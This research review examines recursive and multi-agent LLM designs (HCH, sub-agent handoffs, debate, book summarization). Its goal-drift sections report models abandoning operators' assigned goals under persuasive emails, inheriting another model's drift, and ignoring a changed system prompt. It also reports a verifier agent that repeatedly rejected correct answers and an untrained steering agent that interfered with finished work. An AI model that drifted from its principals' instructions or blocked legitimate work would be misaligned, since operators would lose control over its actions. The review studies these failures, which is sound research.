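*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares the two approaches, with equal numbers of thinking tokens, on questions that require several linked facts. Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that passing messages cannot add information to what one agent could already read, so a single agent should do at least as well if it makes full use of its context. If it doesn't, multi-agent systems should become competitive, which fits the gains of Recursive Language Models on very long texts. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) audits nine studies and puts the average difference in Tran and Kiela's results at 0.7 percentage points in favour of a single agent, which is closer to a tie than their title suggests.

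Across the nine studies, multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 points below baselines that used repeated sampling or a matched budget. Multi-agent systems had beaten a single answer in 123 cases, but 53 of those wins became ties or losses when the single agent could sample several answers and vote. Most of those 53 wins had been small enough to be due to chance. Six of the nine studies were designed to check claims about such systems, so the average may not represent the field.

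In one of the studies, a single call averaged 67.0% accuracy, a vote among five answers 74.7%, and a debate among five agents 71.5%. The vote used the answers the five agents gave before debating, so the discussion required extra computation and lowered accuracy by about three points, although the debate still scored 4.5 points higher than a single call.

A simple model shows how another round of discussion between agents can lower accuracy. In each round, let g be the probability that an agent with a wrong answer switches to the right one, and b the probability that an agent with the right answer switches to a wrong one. If the average accuracy is p, the round changes it by (1 − p)g − pb, which is negative when p is above g/(g + b). With g = 0.2 and b = 0.1, this threshold is two thirds, so a group that starts at 80% falls to 76% after one round. An outside check that blocks most switches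 from right to wrong answers reduces b and raises the threshold towards 100%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of a small Llama model. The debate scored 56.7% on general-knowledge questions, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debaters ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers, so agreement after a debate was a poor sign that the answer was right.

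### What the parent has to judge

Defenders of HCH want many teams to work on the same question in different ways. The parent then receives conflicting answers, and if it simply picks the most common one, it will choose the answer that copies of the person usually give. To do better, it has to recognize a right answer that most copies missed. In Iyengar's formula, the ceiling a/s is above p, the accuracy of a single copy, only if τ, the rate at which the parent accepts right answers, is greater than f, the rate at which it accepts wrong ones.

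Wentworth's catchy message reverses this condition. Suppose each copy is right 40% of the time, and the parent accepts 60% of right answers but 90% of wrong ones because the wrong ones are more persuasive. The parent will then be right at most 31% of the time, however many copies it consults, which is worse than the 40% it would get by taking one copy's answer without judging it. The parent can ask more copies to judge the answers, but they may find the same ones persuasive, as the MATH-500 judges did.

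More copies can also help by taking different parts of a task, as in the financial analysis. The parent then doesn't have to choose between rival answers, but it still has to detect when a part is wrong. In the school trip example, ten more bus calls with the same incomplete handoff would all have returned $1,600. More copies improve the final answer only where the parent can distinguish better answers from worse ones.

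## Experiments on how much context a sub-call receives

In the school trip example, the error was in the root's handoff. A harness can use one of three policies for passing context to a sub-call. It can pass only the sub-question, such as "What do buses for 180 people cost?" It can copy the parent's whole history, including any answers the parent has since rejected. Or it can have the parent write a curated handoff, which adds background the parent has selected as relevant, such as the twelve teachers.

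Passing on only the sub-question is closest to HCH, in which a copy of Hugh sees only the question q. But Hugh writes q and can include background in it, so HCH also allows passing on selected background. Copying the whole history conflicts with Christiano's defence against attacks, because a sub-question that includes its parent's full context cannot be simpler than its parent.

A short handoff can leave out the intent behind a task, as happened with the buses, while a long one can distract the sub-call with irrelevant text, outdated conclusions or a persuasive false claim from another branch.

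### Shortcuts in the full trace

The theoretical case for isolation is about what a model learns in training. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same small network to solve problems with and without isolated sub-calls. The team includes the three researchers who proved the theorems on recursion depth.

The problems are expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), where only the last digit of each result is kept. The recursive model starts a sub-call for square(double(2)), which starts another for double(2). The inner call returns 4, the outer one returns 6 (the last digit of 16), and the root adds 1 and returns 7. Each call's context contains only its own expression and the answers to its sub-calls. The chain-of-thought model writes the same steps in one sequence, so each step has all the earlier ones in context.

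On problems like those in training, seeing everything costs little. Yang and colleagues assume an idealized learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its n training examples. If the correct rule takes L bits to describe, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

error rate ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A network that reads the full trace can find the part that belongs to the current call and apply the isolated model's rule to that part. This makes the rule longer by roughly a constant factor. With L = 1,000, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the limit on the error rate is 0.7%, and doubling L raises it only to 1.4%.

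On unfamiliar problems, the shortest rule can fail badly. Let x be a full trace, Π(x) the part that the current call would see in isolation, and g the correct rule, so that the right next token is g(Π(x)). Suppose the learner finds a rule h that fits every full training trace and is shorter than any rule that fits the isolated parts. Then for at least one training trace,

h(x) = g(Π(x)), but h(Π(x)) ≠ g(Π(x)).

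The learner gets this step right inside the trace but wrong when the same sub-question appears alone. If h gave the right answer on every isolated part, it would be one of the rules that fit those parts, so it could not be shorter than all of them.

Such a gap in length cannot arise if the training data also contain every part on its own, although the learner can still arrive at a rule that uses the surrounding text when the lengths tie. Part of the danger therefore comes from training only on full traces.

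In the main experiment, the networks trained on traces of up to 595 tokens and then faced longer ones.

| Trace length, relative to the training limit | Isolated calls | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| Over 5 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

By about twice the training length, the full-trace model did no better than guessing a digit, which would be right about 10% of the time. The isolated model's accuracy fell only when individual calls became longer than any in its training data.

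To find out what the full-trace model had learned instead, the researchers planted shortcuts in the training problems. In one set, a value returned by a call deep in the expression always equalled the final answer. Both models scored 100% on new problems with this pattern. When the researchers broke the pattern, the isolated model scored 87.3% and the full-trace model scored 7.0%. The full-trace model gave the planted value as its answer in 92.7% of cases. It also learned a shortcut planted in another set, which was based on whether the final answer fell at an odd or even position in the trace.

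These results come from six-layer networks working on artificial expressions, and because the shortcuts were planted, they don't show how common such patterns are in ordinary text. The theory also guarantees correct answers only on isolated parts that appeared in training. Its most important assumption for HCH is that the correct answer depends only on what the isolated call can see. That is true of double(2), which contains everything needed to evaluate it, but it was not true of the question about the buses. Isolation removes misleading cues from a complete handoff, but it doesn't help a parent write a complete one.

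### Three policies on GAIA

In most tree-like systems, developers use existing models and change only what each one receives. In *AOrchestra*, Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested all three policies on such a system. Its orchestrator delegates all work on a task to sub-agents, which are sub-calls that can use tools repeatedly before reporting back. For each one, it writes an instruction, selects context, and chooses the tools and the model. The orchestrator can make up to ten attempts at a task, and a separate model summarizes what each sub-agent did.

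The comparison used 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require several steps and tools such as web search. The sub-agents received an instruction alone, the orchestrator's full history, or parts of that history that the orchestrator selected. The table gives the number of tasks solved.

| Context | Level 1 (19 tasks) | Level 2 (27 tasks) | Level 3 (4 tasks) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
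| None | 17 | 22 | 3 | 42 (84%) |
| Full history | 18 | 21 | 3 | 42 (84%) |
| Curated | 19 | 24 | 3 | 46 (92%) |

The paper reports averages of 86%, 84% and 96%, but its percentages for the three levels correspond to 19, 27 and 4 tasks, which gives the totals above. Curation therefore solved four more tasks than either alternative. Even if it solved every task the other policy did, a lead of four to nothing on the tasks where their results differed would arise by chance one time in eight.

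Even in the condition without context, every sub-agent apparently received the original question. The published prompt for sub-agents on GAIA includes it "for reference", and Ruan and colleagues say that they changed only the context field between conditions. The comparison therefore tested whether earlier findings help. It could not show how much worse sub-agents perform without the original question.

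In one run, an orchestrator that curated the context for its sub-agents passed on both a wrong guess and a useful finding. The task was to determine how many of the twelve Chinese zodiac animals in a museum's 2015 exhibition had a visible hand. In the first handoff, the orchestrator suggested catalogue numbers from prior knowledge, and the sub-agent found that they belonged to unrelated drawings. The orchestrator warned against those numbers in the next handoff. The fifth sub-agent ran out of time, but its record included the observation that the snake's hands were hidden in its sleeves, and the orchestrator added this to the sixth handoff. After ten attempts and about $3 in model costs, the orchestrator gave the correct answer, 11.

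### Conclusions the parent has abandoned

With a full history, later sub-agents would have seen both the wrong catalogue numbers and the warning about them. *The Delegation Danger Band* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) tested what happens when a sub-agent receives a conclusion that its parent has since corrected.

In one example, the evidence lists spending of $40 and $30 on groceries and $50, $25 and $40 on dining. The sub-agent must identify the category with the highest total. A current note lists dining as the highest. A stale note lists groceries, which was true before the later dining entries arrived. A sub-agent that starts fresh sees only the evidence. Under the curated policy it also sees the current note, and under the full policy it sees the evidence and the current note followed by 1 to 32 copies of the stale one. The evidence is always enough to find the answer, so missing information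 cannot explain why a sub-agent chooses groceries.

The researchers ran five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model on adding and counting tasks with four options. In the last column, the sub-agent saw the evidence and the stale notes but no current note.

| Model | Fresh start | Curated | Full, 32 stale copies | Stale notes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 53% | 82% | 53% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 66% | 97% | 47% | 1% |
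| Qwen3-4B | 82% | 100% | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85% | 100% | 98% | 6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

With 32 stale copies, the smallest model (1.7B) scored 19 points below its own fresh start, while the three larger models scored 13 to 20 points above theirs. The larger models gained because the current note was still there, and the stale copies lowered their scores by at most three points compared with the curated handoff. The stale copies lowered the smallest model's score by about 30 points, which outweighed its gain from the current note. Hu and Ramachandran call the range in which a model does worse than a fresh start a "danger band".

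Control tests with the 1.7B model on 40 of the scenarios suggest that the meaning of the notes caused the harm. The model scored 15 points below a fresh start with the stale copies, but 33 points above it with neutral filler of the same length and 36 points above it with 32 copies of the correct note. With reworded stale notes, it scored 11 points below a fresh start, although that drop could be due to chance. Letting the model reason before answering did not help.

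Task difficulty does not explain the difference between models. When the researchers adjusted a counting task so that the 1.7B and 8B models both scored about 70% from a fresh start, stale copies still left the small model 12 points below that and the large one 27 points above. But larger models can also do worse than from a fresh start, as Llama-3.1-8B did by 14 points on a harder adding task. On two existing question sets, MuSiQue and HotpotQA, no model did significantly worse with the full history than from a fresh start.

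The harm to the 1.7B model depended on the order of the notes. It appeared when the stale copies came last, but when they came first, the model scored 14 points above a fresh start. In an ordinary history, a rejected conclusion comes before its correction, so the main experiment used an unusually harmful order. Hu and Ramachandran argue that an agent that keeps rewriting a summary of its work may repeat an old conclusion as its latest note. That can happen, but it is a narrower problem than copying a history in its original order.

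The last column of the table is more worrying, where no current note contradicted the stale ones. All four models tested followed the stale notes in at least 69% of cases. The 8B model did so 94% of the time, even though it could have found the answer from the evidence 85% of the time. The larger models had seemed to resist outdated information, but they were mainly comparing two notes rather than checking either against the evidence.

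### A parent that writes its own notes

The earlier notes came from templates, so the researchers also ran a live test in which a parent model wrote the notes. They asked the parent for a note with running totals but withheld the largest transaction in the winning category, so the note should name the wrong leader. They then showed the parent the missing transaction and asked for a corrected note. A second copy of the same model received the evidence, the corrected note and up to 32 copies of the original.

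A single old note now lowered the 1.7B model's accuracy by 17 points compared with a fresh start, and 32 copies lowered it by 43. With 32 copies, the other three models scored within six points of a fresh start, and those differences could be due to chance. When the parent passed on only a brief remark without the totals, no model's accuracy suffered. A worked calculation apparently had more influence than a bare claim, a small example of how Wentworth's catchy message could spread.

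The 8B parent made the expected mistake and then corrected it in 85% of the 60 scenarios, the 4B parent in 82%, the 1.7B parent in 50% and the smallest in 5%. When the researchers counted only those scenarios, the 1.7B model lost 26 points with 32 copies, and the 4B and 8B models gained 13 and 14. They write that this restriction increases the estimated harm to the 1.7B model, but in their figures the harm decreases. Some of the original loss probably came from "corrected" notes that were still wrong.

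### Separate contexts for a robot arm

*RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compares sub-agents with a single agent working in one conversation. In the sub-agent system, a main agent plans tasks for a simulated robot arm, such as clearing objects from a table. It passes each subgoal, with the relevant constraints and background, to a sub-agent. The sub-agent studies camera images, picks the points and angles for the gripper, and retries when a movement fails. It then reports the outcome and the reason for it, with a current image and any unresolved problems. Both agents use Gemini-3.8-Flash.

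If Hᵢ is the main agent's history before subgoal gᵢ, and hᵢ is everything that happens in the sub-agent's context, the history afterwards is

Hᵢ₊₁ = Hᵢ + (gᵢ, report on hᵢ).

The history therefore grows by one instruction and one report per subgoal, no matter how many attempts the sub-agent needed. The single agent had the same model, tools and instructions, but kept every image and failed attempt in its context.

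| | With sub-agents | One context |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes, out of 120 | 54 (45.0%) | 49 (40.8%) |
| Average input per model call (tokens) | 13,070 | 55,010 |
| Total tokens per episode | 596,800 | 2,909,000 |
| API cost per episode | $0.51 | $1.22 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the accumulated history may have burdened the single agent. A difference of five successes in 120 could easily be due to chance, so there is only weak evidence that separate contexts made the robot more successful. The evidence that they reduced token use is much clearer. Both arrangements made about 41 model calls per episode, but the single agent processed almost five times as many tokens. The sub-agents' reports seem to have contained enough information for the main agent to continue, at least on tasks where each new image also showed it the state of the table.

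Every sub-agent in the experiment received curated context. The result therefore supports using separate contexts rather than a single one, but it can't show whether a bare subgoal or the full history would have worked as well.

### What a parent must know to curate

Both studies that compared curated context with the alternatives recommend curation. Hu and Ramachandran found the larger gain. Across the four smaller models, curated handoffs averaged 94.8%, compared with 73.7% for the full history with 32 stale copies and 71.5% for a fresh start. Curation also beat the full history by 10 points on MuSiQue and 7 on HotpotQA. But the researchers wrote the handoffs themselves, knowing which conclusion was correct, and they describe the result as an upper bound. The curated note also contained the answer ("dining leads"), so the sub-agent did not need to add anything up.

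A real parent will sometimes pass on a wrong note. Suppose its note is right with probability c, and that the sub-agent's accuracy is a₁ with a right note, a₀ with a wrong one and r from a fresh start. The note raises accuracy on average only if c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀ > r, which means

c > (r − a₀) / (a₁ − a₀).

For the 8B model, the table gives a₁ = 1.00, a₀ = 0.06 and r = 0.85, so the parent must be right more than 84% of the time. For the 1.7B model, the threshold is 68%. The a₀ figures come from tests with 32 stale copies. A single wrong note might do less damage, which would lower the thresholds.

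Both thresholds are close to r, the sub-agent's own accuracy, because a sub-agent that almost always follows the note is about as accurate as the note. In HCH, parent and child are copies of the same person, so a parent's answer to the child's question adds little unless the parent has seen more evidence or spent longer on it. Sharing the parent's answer also makes redundancy less useful, because copies that adopt it no longer make independent errors.

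A parent can avoid this by passing on facts and constraints without its own conclusions, as was needed in the school trip example. The parent still has to know which facts matter, and the models that most need curated handoffs may be the worst at writing them. Removing the 32 stale notes improved the 1.7B model's accuracy by 50 points, but the 4B model's by only three and the 8B model's by only two. Yet as a parent in the live test, the 1.7B model went through the expected error and correction only half of the time. Curation is therefore most promising when a strong model delegates to a weaker one, which is not how HCH works.

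AOrchestra's results also depended on the parent model, the orchestrator. With Gemini-3-Flash as both the orchestrator and the sub-agents, the system solved 80.0% of the 165 tasks in GAIA's validation set. With the much smaller Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator and the same sub-agents, it solved 57.0%. Training Qwen3-8B on about 2,000 of Gemini's orchestration runs raised the score to 68.5%, but the trained model also made 56% more attempts. The orchestrator both divides the task and writes the handoffs, so these figures don't show how much of the difference came from poor handoffs.

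Lee and colleagues had their system learn from its failures what to pass on. After each round of 40 tasks, a model read the main agent's instructions and the reports it got back, then revised a written guide for later runs. Agents had lost or miscounted objects in the middle of a task, so the first revision told them to make a checklist of targets, quantities, order and positions. Successes rose from 19 to 20 after the first revision and to 22 after the second, and did not change after the third. The gains could be due to chance, and the researchers measured them on the same tasks that had prompted the revisions.

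Their sub-agents can also return a subgoal to the main agent if they can't make progress without changing it. This resembles the caution that Christiano wants each layer to preserve, but it works only if the sub-agent can tell that something is wrong. A sub-agent can detect that a gripper has closed on nothing, but the bus call had no information showing that the teachers were missing. Each level of a tree adds more chances for such omissions, so an instruction that survives one handoff may still be lost over dozens.

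## Measurements of goal drift and lost instructions

A call can stop serving the goal at the root of its tree for three reasons. The goal may be missing from its context, as the twelve teachers were missing from the question about buses. The goal may be present but applied to the wrong thing, as when a call treats teachers as free on the buses instead of at the museum. Or the call may interpret the goal correctly but give a subgoal more weight, for example by booking only four buses to keep the price down even though the teachers are in its context. The remedy is to supply the goal if it is missing, or to get the call to give it more weight if it is already there.

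### Taking away an agent's plan

Arjmandi distinguishes two kinds of drift in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026). In commitment drift, the intention is absent from later contexts. In binding drift, the goal and its object are both present, but the model loses the connection between them. To measure the two separately, Arjmandi built an agent that plays interactive games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark.

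Ordinary code around the model provides two aids that an experimenter can switch off. One repeats every active goal in each prompt, next to the objects it concerns. The other stores a plan and gives its steps to the model. In every run, the code also works out the plan that the complete system would have followed, without showing it to the model. A turn counts as abandonment if the model neither takes the planned action nor acts on the planned target, and as a binding error if it takes the planned action on the wrong object.

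With both aids on, the rates of abandonment and binding errors were both 0.00. Switching off the stored plan raised abandonment to 1.00 but left binding errors at 0.00, which Arjmandi takes as evidence that the two kinds of drift are separate.

The evidence is thin. The 1.00 comes from two runs of one game, because a third run produced no plan to compare with. In those two runs, the other aid still repeated the goals in every prompt, so the model lacked only its plan, and it was counted as abandoning a plan it had never seen. Binding errors stayed at zero even when Arjmandi switched off the aid meant to prevent them, because the code checks every target itself, so Arjmandi never observed binding drift. Arjmandi also reports that the agent completed no level in any of 52 runs, so the runs cannot show whether either kind of drift affects success. The two terms are useful, but the results show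 little more than that an agent follows a stored plan when it has access to one.

### Instructions passed down a long chain

Agents that hand over their work dozens of times provide better evidence about missing goals. *Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used StuLife, a benchmark that simulates a student's semester as a sequence of 1,284 tasks. An agent typically needs 3,000 to 5,000 model calls to get through it, far more than fit in one context. Whenever an agent's context was 70% full, the harness prompted it to hand all the remaining work to a sub-agent, which later did the same, so the calls formed a chain.

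In JAZ, a harness built by Li and colleagues, everything the model sees is also a variable in its code session, so an agent can pass on its original prompt and the full record of past work by writing the variables' names. In a control version, each agent had to retype the prompt for its successor and keep its own list of past outputs. Li and colleagues also tested agents that started each task with no memory, and Letta, which has a purpose-built searchable memory. All four systems used GPT-5.4 nano.

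| | All 939 graded tasks | 207 tasks needing distant recall | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| New agent for each task, no memory | 52.5% | 24.8% | $4.40 |
| Sub-agents that recopy the prompt | 60.0% | 32.0% | $13.10 |
| Letta | 70.9% | 61.8% | $42.10 |
| JAZ, prompt and history by reference | 72.6% | 69.9% | $18.30 |

On distant-recall tasks, which use information from more than 50 tasks earlier, the worst of three JAZ runs scored 66.7% and the best control run scored 36.2%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap was much smaller on the other 732 graded tasks, at about 73% for JAZ and 68% for the control. The environment supplied the text of each new task, so an agent could often do it without the original prompt.

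Li and colleagues traced one exam question from near the end of the semester to see what had gone wrong. The question asked which of four options correctly applied a fictional protocol taught in a lecture 497 tasks earlier. In one JAZ run, agents had handed over the work 69 times by that point. The agent that received the question searched the stored history for the protocols' names, found the lectures and answered correctly.

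The control's original prompt warned that the exam covered made-up protocols and explained how to keep a record of past work. Both instructions disappeared after dozens of handoffs. The agent then had no record to search and no indication that it needed one, so it answered incorrectly from general knowledge. JAZ got this question right in all three runs and the control in none.

The gap of 38 percentage points does not measure lost instructions alone. The control also lacked JAZ's automatic record of past work, so some agents may have remembered their instructions and still kept a poor record. Li and colleagues did not count how often the instructions disappeared.

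Even a small chance of losing an instruction at each handoff adds up over many handoffs. If an instruction survives each handoff with probability 0.98, it survives 69 handoffs with probability 0.98⁶⁹, or about 25%. For a 95% chance of surviving all 69, the survival rate per handoff would have to be about 99.93%. In Christiano's ten-level tree, an instruction crosses only nine handoffs to reach the bottom, so at 98% per handoff it would arrive 83% of the time. But the bottom level contains a billion people, so on average about 170 million of them would be working without it.

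Copies in weak HCH would have to recopy their instructions, as the control agents did, while strong HCH allows pointers, as JAZ does. A pointer preserves only the text it points to, and each JAZ agent still wrote its own summary of progress and next steps for its successor. The study did not measure how far those summaries strayed from the original task.

Reliable transmission also preserves mistakes. Li and colleagues built another version of the control with smolagents, a public software library, and it passed only 30.2% of all graded tasks, well below the agents with no memory. They blame a line in the library's prompt that describes a sub-agent as "a real human". Agents that lacked information kept delegating the search for it to this supposed person.

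### Competing goals in one context

Another aim can outweigh the goal while the goal is still in the context, so researchers can study this problem in a single long conversation. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models from 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) manage a simulated stock portfolio. The operator's standing instructions, given in the system prompt, were either to maximize profits or to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies the model invested in. The fastest-growing companies were also the heavy emitters, so the model could not do both.

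Let φ_b be the share of the budget that a model puts into stocks serving its assigned goal when nothing pushes it elsewhere, and φ_e the share in a test run. The drift score for the model's purchases is

drift = max(0, φ_b − φ_e).

If the share falls from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

In one test, the model read emails and news articles favoring the other goal over 30 simulated quarters, but none contained a direct instruction to switch. With a prompt that only stated the goal, drift reached 0.25 to 0.37 when the goal was low emissions and 0.51 to 0.93 when it was profit. An agent that lost track of its goal and bought stocks at random from a balanced list would score about 0.5, so a score just above that does not show that an agent adopted the other goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored above 0.9 with the profit goal, meaning they put almost nothing into the profitable stocks.

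Drift nearly vanished when the prompt added that this was the model's "one and only goal" and told it to ignore the other goal. A parent in a tree could word its instructions to sub-calls the same way, but that would work against the caution Christiano hopes for. A sub-call that ignores everything except its subgoal has less reason to check with its parent when the subgoal is a bad measure of what the user wants, as with Zhu's YouTube views.

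While writing the emails, Arike and colleagues also noticed that blunt demands worked less well than appeals to being helpful, harmless or honest, such as a message about the pension funds that would benefit. They did not test this formally, but it fits Wentworth's worry that persuasive messages are the ones that will spread through a tree.

A further experiment made the competing aim a real subgoal. The prompt told the model to maximize profits until the fund reached $5 billion and then to minimize emissions, which included selling its high-emission stocks. The model had to notice on its own when the fund reached the target. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, even with the strongly worded prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 of its runs, including some with a 64-quarter profit phase, and was only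 slightly slow to sell the old ones. The models were generally worse at selling old stocks than at choosing new ones, so the effects of a subgoal can persist after it ends.

To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length. This caused much less drift in most cases, so distance from the system prompt was not the main problem. They suspected that the models were copying the pattern of their own earlier actions. To test this, they replaced those actions with random text, and drift rose as they added more of it. But an agent that copied random text would make no trades and receive the maximum drift score, so this test cannot distinguish a changed goal from a broken agent. Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant, but they later call pattern-matching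 the "primary mechanism".

### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

If models copy their own earlier actions, they may also copy another agent's. In a small test by Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought some of the wrong stocks when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase, but none when it continued from its own. Most of the differences in that test could be due to chance.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, examined the effect with newer models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, and versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without extended reasoning. They changed the score to reflect everything the agent currently holds,

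drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (amount serving the goal − amount opposing it) / total budget,

so that an agent can recover by selling. For a fully invested agent, the score is simply the share of its money in the wrong stocks.

On their own, all the newer models showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from the profit goal, and had it manage the next 10 quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and often increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually recognized the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it fully. When the inherited record contained a 32-quarter subgoal that GPT-4o-mini had failed to abandon, only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the drift score to zero.

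Many of the models that failed invested new money in line with the goal but kept the old holdings, although the prompt told them to use the entire budget. In a run with no inherited record, Qwen3-235B named two holdings as "prime candidates for sale" and then kept them because it had "no explicit sell orders". Unclear prompt wording caused some of this behaviour. GPT-5-mini drifted under a prompt that did not mention existing investments, and recovered fully under one that did.

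Another of their tests more closely resembles what can happen in a tree of copies when a parent gives a sub-call a new task together with the full history of the old one. A model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers silently changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched too, and in one run wrote that it had been doing "the complete opposite of my mandate".

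A simple obedience test, in which the system prompt and a user's message gave opposite goals, did not predict any of this well. Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the most likely to inherit drift.

The effect also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, regardless of their condition, while messages urged the model to put the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o-mini, though Menon and colleagues ran each condition only five times. An agent that drifted in this task prioritized patients by medical need, so the score measures departure from the assigned goal, not harm.

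### Roles that override the task

In a system of specialized agents, an agent may put the subgoal set by its role ahead of the overall task. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a verifier that kept rejecting answers the other agents had already found, sending them back for repeated revision. They attribute this to the verifier giving too much weight to its aim of accepting only answers beyond doubt.

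They support the claim with one example and earlier research, and do not measure how often their verifier rejected correct work. A verifier that is bad at recognizing correct answers would behave the same way. Asking the same model to judge the same answers without calling it a verifier would help distinguish the two explanations.

Adding a verifier can lower the score. A single search agent averaged 42.7 on seven sets of questions, scored by how many words its answer shared with the correct one. Adding a verifier that could reject the agent's answer up to three times lowered the average to about 41.6. After being trained on whether its decisions improved the final answer, the verifier raised the average to about 44.9.

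Their main proposal is a steering agent that watches the work in progress and can add advice or send work back. They tested it on a pipeline with a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer.

| Steering | Average score | Agent turns per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 9.2 |
| Untrained, at about a quarter of turns | 41.4 | 13.5 |
| Untrained, at every handoff | 35.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained, at about a quarter of turns | 46.4 | 10.4 |
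| Trained, at every handoff | 47.8 | 11.9 |

The untrained steering agent seems to have repeated the verifier's mistake by interfering with work that should have passed. This complicates the hope of making HCH safe by spending most of its effort on criticism, because critics can drift too. With training, steering at every handoff raised the average score on questions that combine several facts from about 36 to 46, but slightly lowered it on single-fact questions. The gain does not show that drift was the original problem, because the steering agent used a stronger model than the agents it supervised, and its advice may simply have helped them answer the questions.

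### How much of this applies to a tree

Most of these measurements come from a single context, or from one model continuing another model's context. Li and colleagues tested dozens of handoffs, but arranged them in a chain, and the agents in Shen and colleagues' pipeline worked in a fixed order. None of the five studies tracked a goal through a tree that branched at several levels.

Isolated calls, like the copies in HCH, do not receive a parent's drifted history, but they depend on the parent to restate the goal. Passing the history by reference might reduce exposure to drift without this dependence, since a sub-agent would have the exact instructions and would read only the parts of the history it looked up. Li and colleagues did not test this with a history in which earlier agents had drifted.

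An agent can also lose an instruction without acquiring a new goal. The agent that failed the exam question was still trying to answer correctly. Some of the stock traders did take up a new goal. When Arike and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini what goal it was pursuing, after a profit phase and further pressure, it usually described something other than its assigned goal. But none of these cases is emergent goal pursuit, because the researchers had put the competing goal into the traders' prompt and emails, and the verifier got its role from its developers.

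A lost instruction can look like a new goal. If all the agents forget that an exam is about a fictional world, they will tend to give the same real-world answers because they share the same training. They then make similar errors even though no agent is trying to make them. Restoring the instruction would help distinguish a lost instruction from a new goal. Agents that had only lacked the instruction should start to answer correctly, while a system with its own goal should keep pursuing it.

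## Human-annotated studies of recursive book summarization

Book summarization is a simple setting for studying how information moves up a tree. In hierarchical merging, a harness cuts the text into pieces, a separate model call summarizes each piece, and further calls summarize the summaries until only one is left. The harness cuts by length, so no model has to find a good way to divide the problem. Every call has the same job, and anyone who has read the book can check the final summary against it. The models in these studies are out of date, so their scores are only of historical interest, but the studies still show what kinds of mistakes reach the final summary.

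### Training a model to summarize in parts

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize whole novels recursively. The team, which Christiano helped manage, wanted to know whether decomposition could help people supervise a task too long for them to judge directly. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one step of the divided task took. They describe their method as a version of iterated amplification with a fixed decomposition.

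A typical tree had four levels, which is a recursion depth of 3.

| Level | Calls | What each call summarized | Longest summary allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | about 200 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens |
| First merge | about 20 | 10 to 13 leaf summaries | 192 tokens |
| Second merge | about 3 | up to 8 summaries | 384 tokens |
| Root | 1 | the remaining summaries | 384 tokens |

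At these limits, a book of 120,000 tokens shrinks to 25,600, then 3,840, then about 1,150, and finally 384. Each call also received as many of the preceding summaries from its own level as would fit, to provide background on the story so far.

Labellers first wrote summaries for the model to imitate. They then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and the researchers trained it further on these choices. The labellers judged each summary only against the text that the call had received, so they could reward a call for accurately repeating a false statement from the level below. Wu and colleagues thought that letting labellers consult the book might have reduced this problem, but GPT-3's short context was one obstacle to letting the model consult it too.

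The final test used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads. Two labellers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but their average was much higher than the model's.

The whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any single step in the tree. Wu and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate at each level. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of ratings used different standards. A root call could summarize its input perfectly and still produce a bad summary of the book, and only the labellers who had read the book would notice. The gap shows that good individual steps did not produce a good summary of the whole book, but it does not measure how much each level contributed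 to the lower scores.

The researchers also found that the input summaries got worse higher in the tree. When these were less coherent, labellers agreed less about which of two merged summaries was better, so the training signal got worse too. Training on the whole tree produced no better book summaries than training on one first-level merge and its leaves. More training on the leaves generally improved the summaries one level up, although the team did not measure this systematically.

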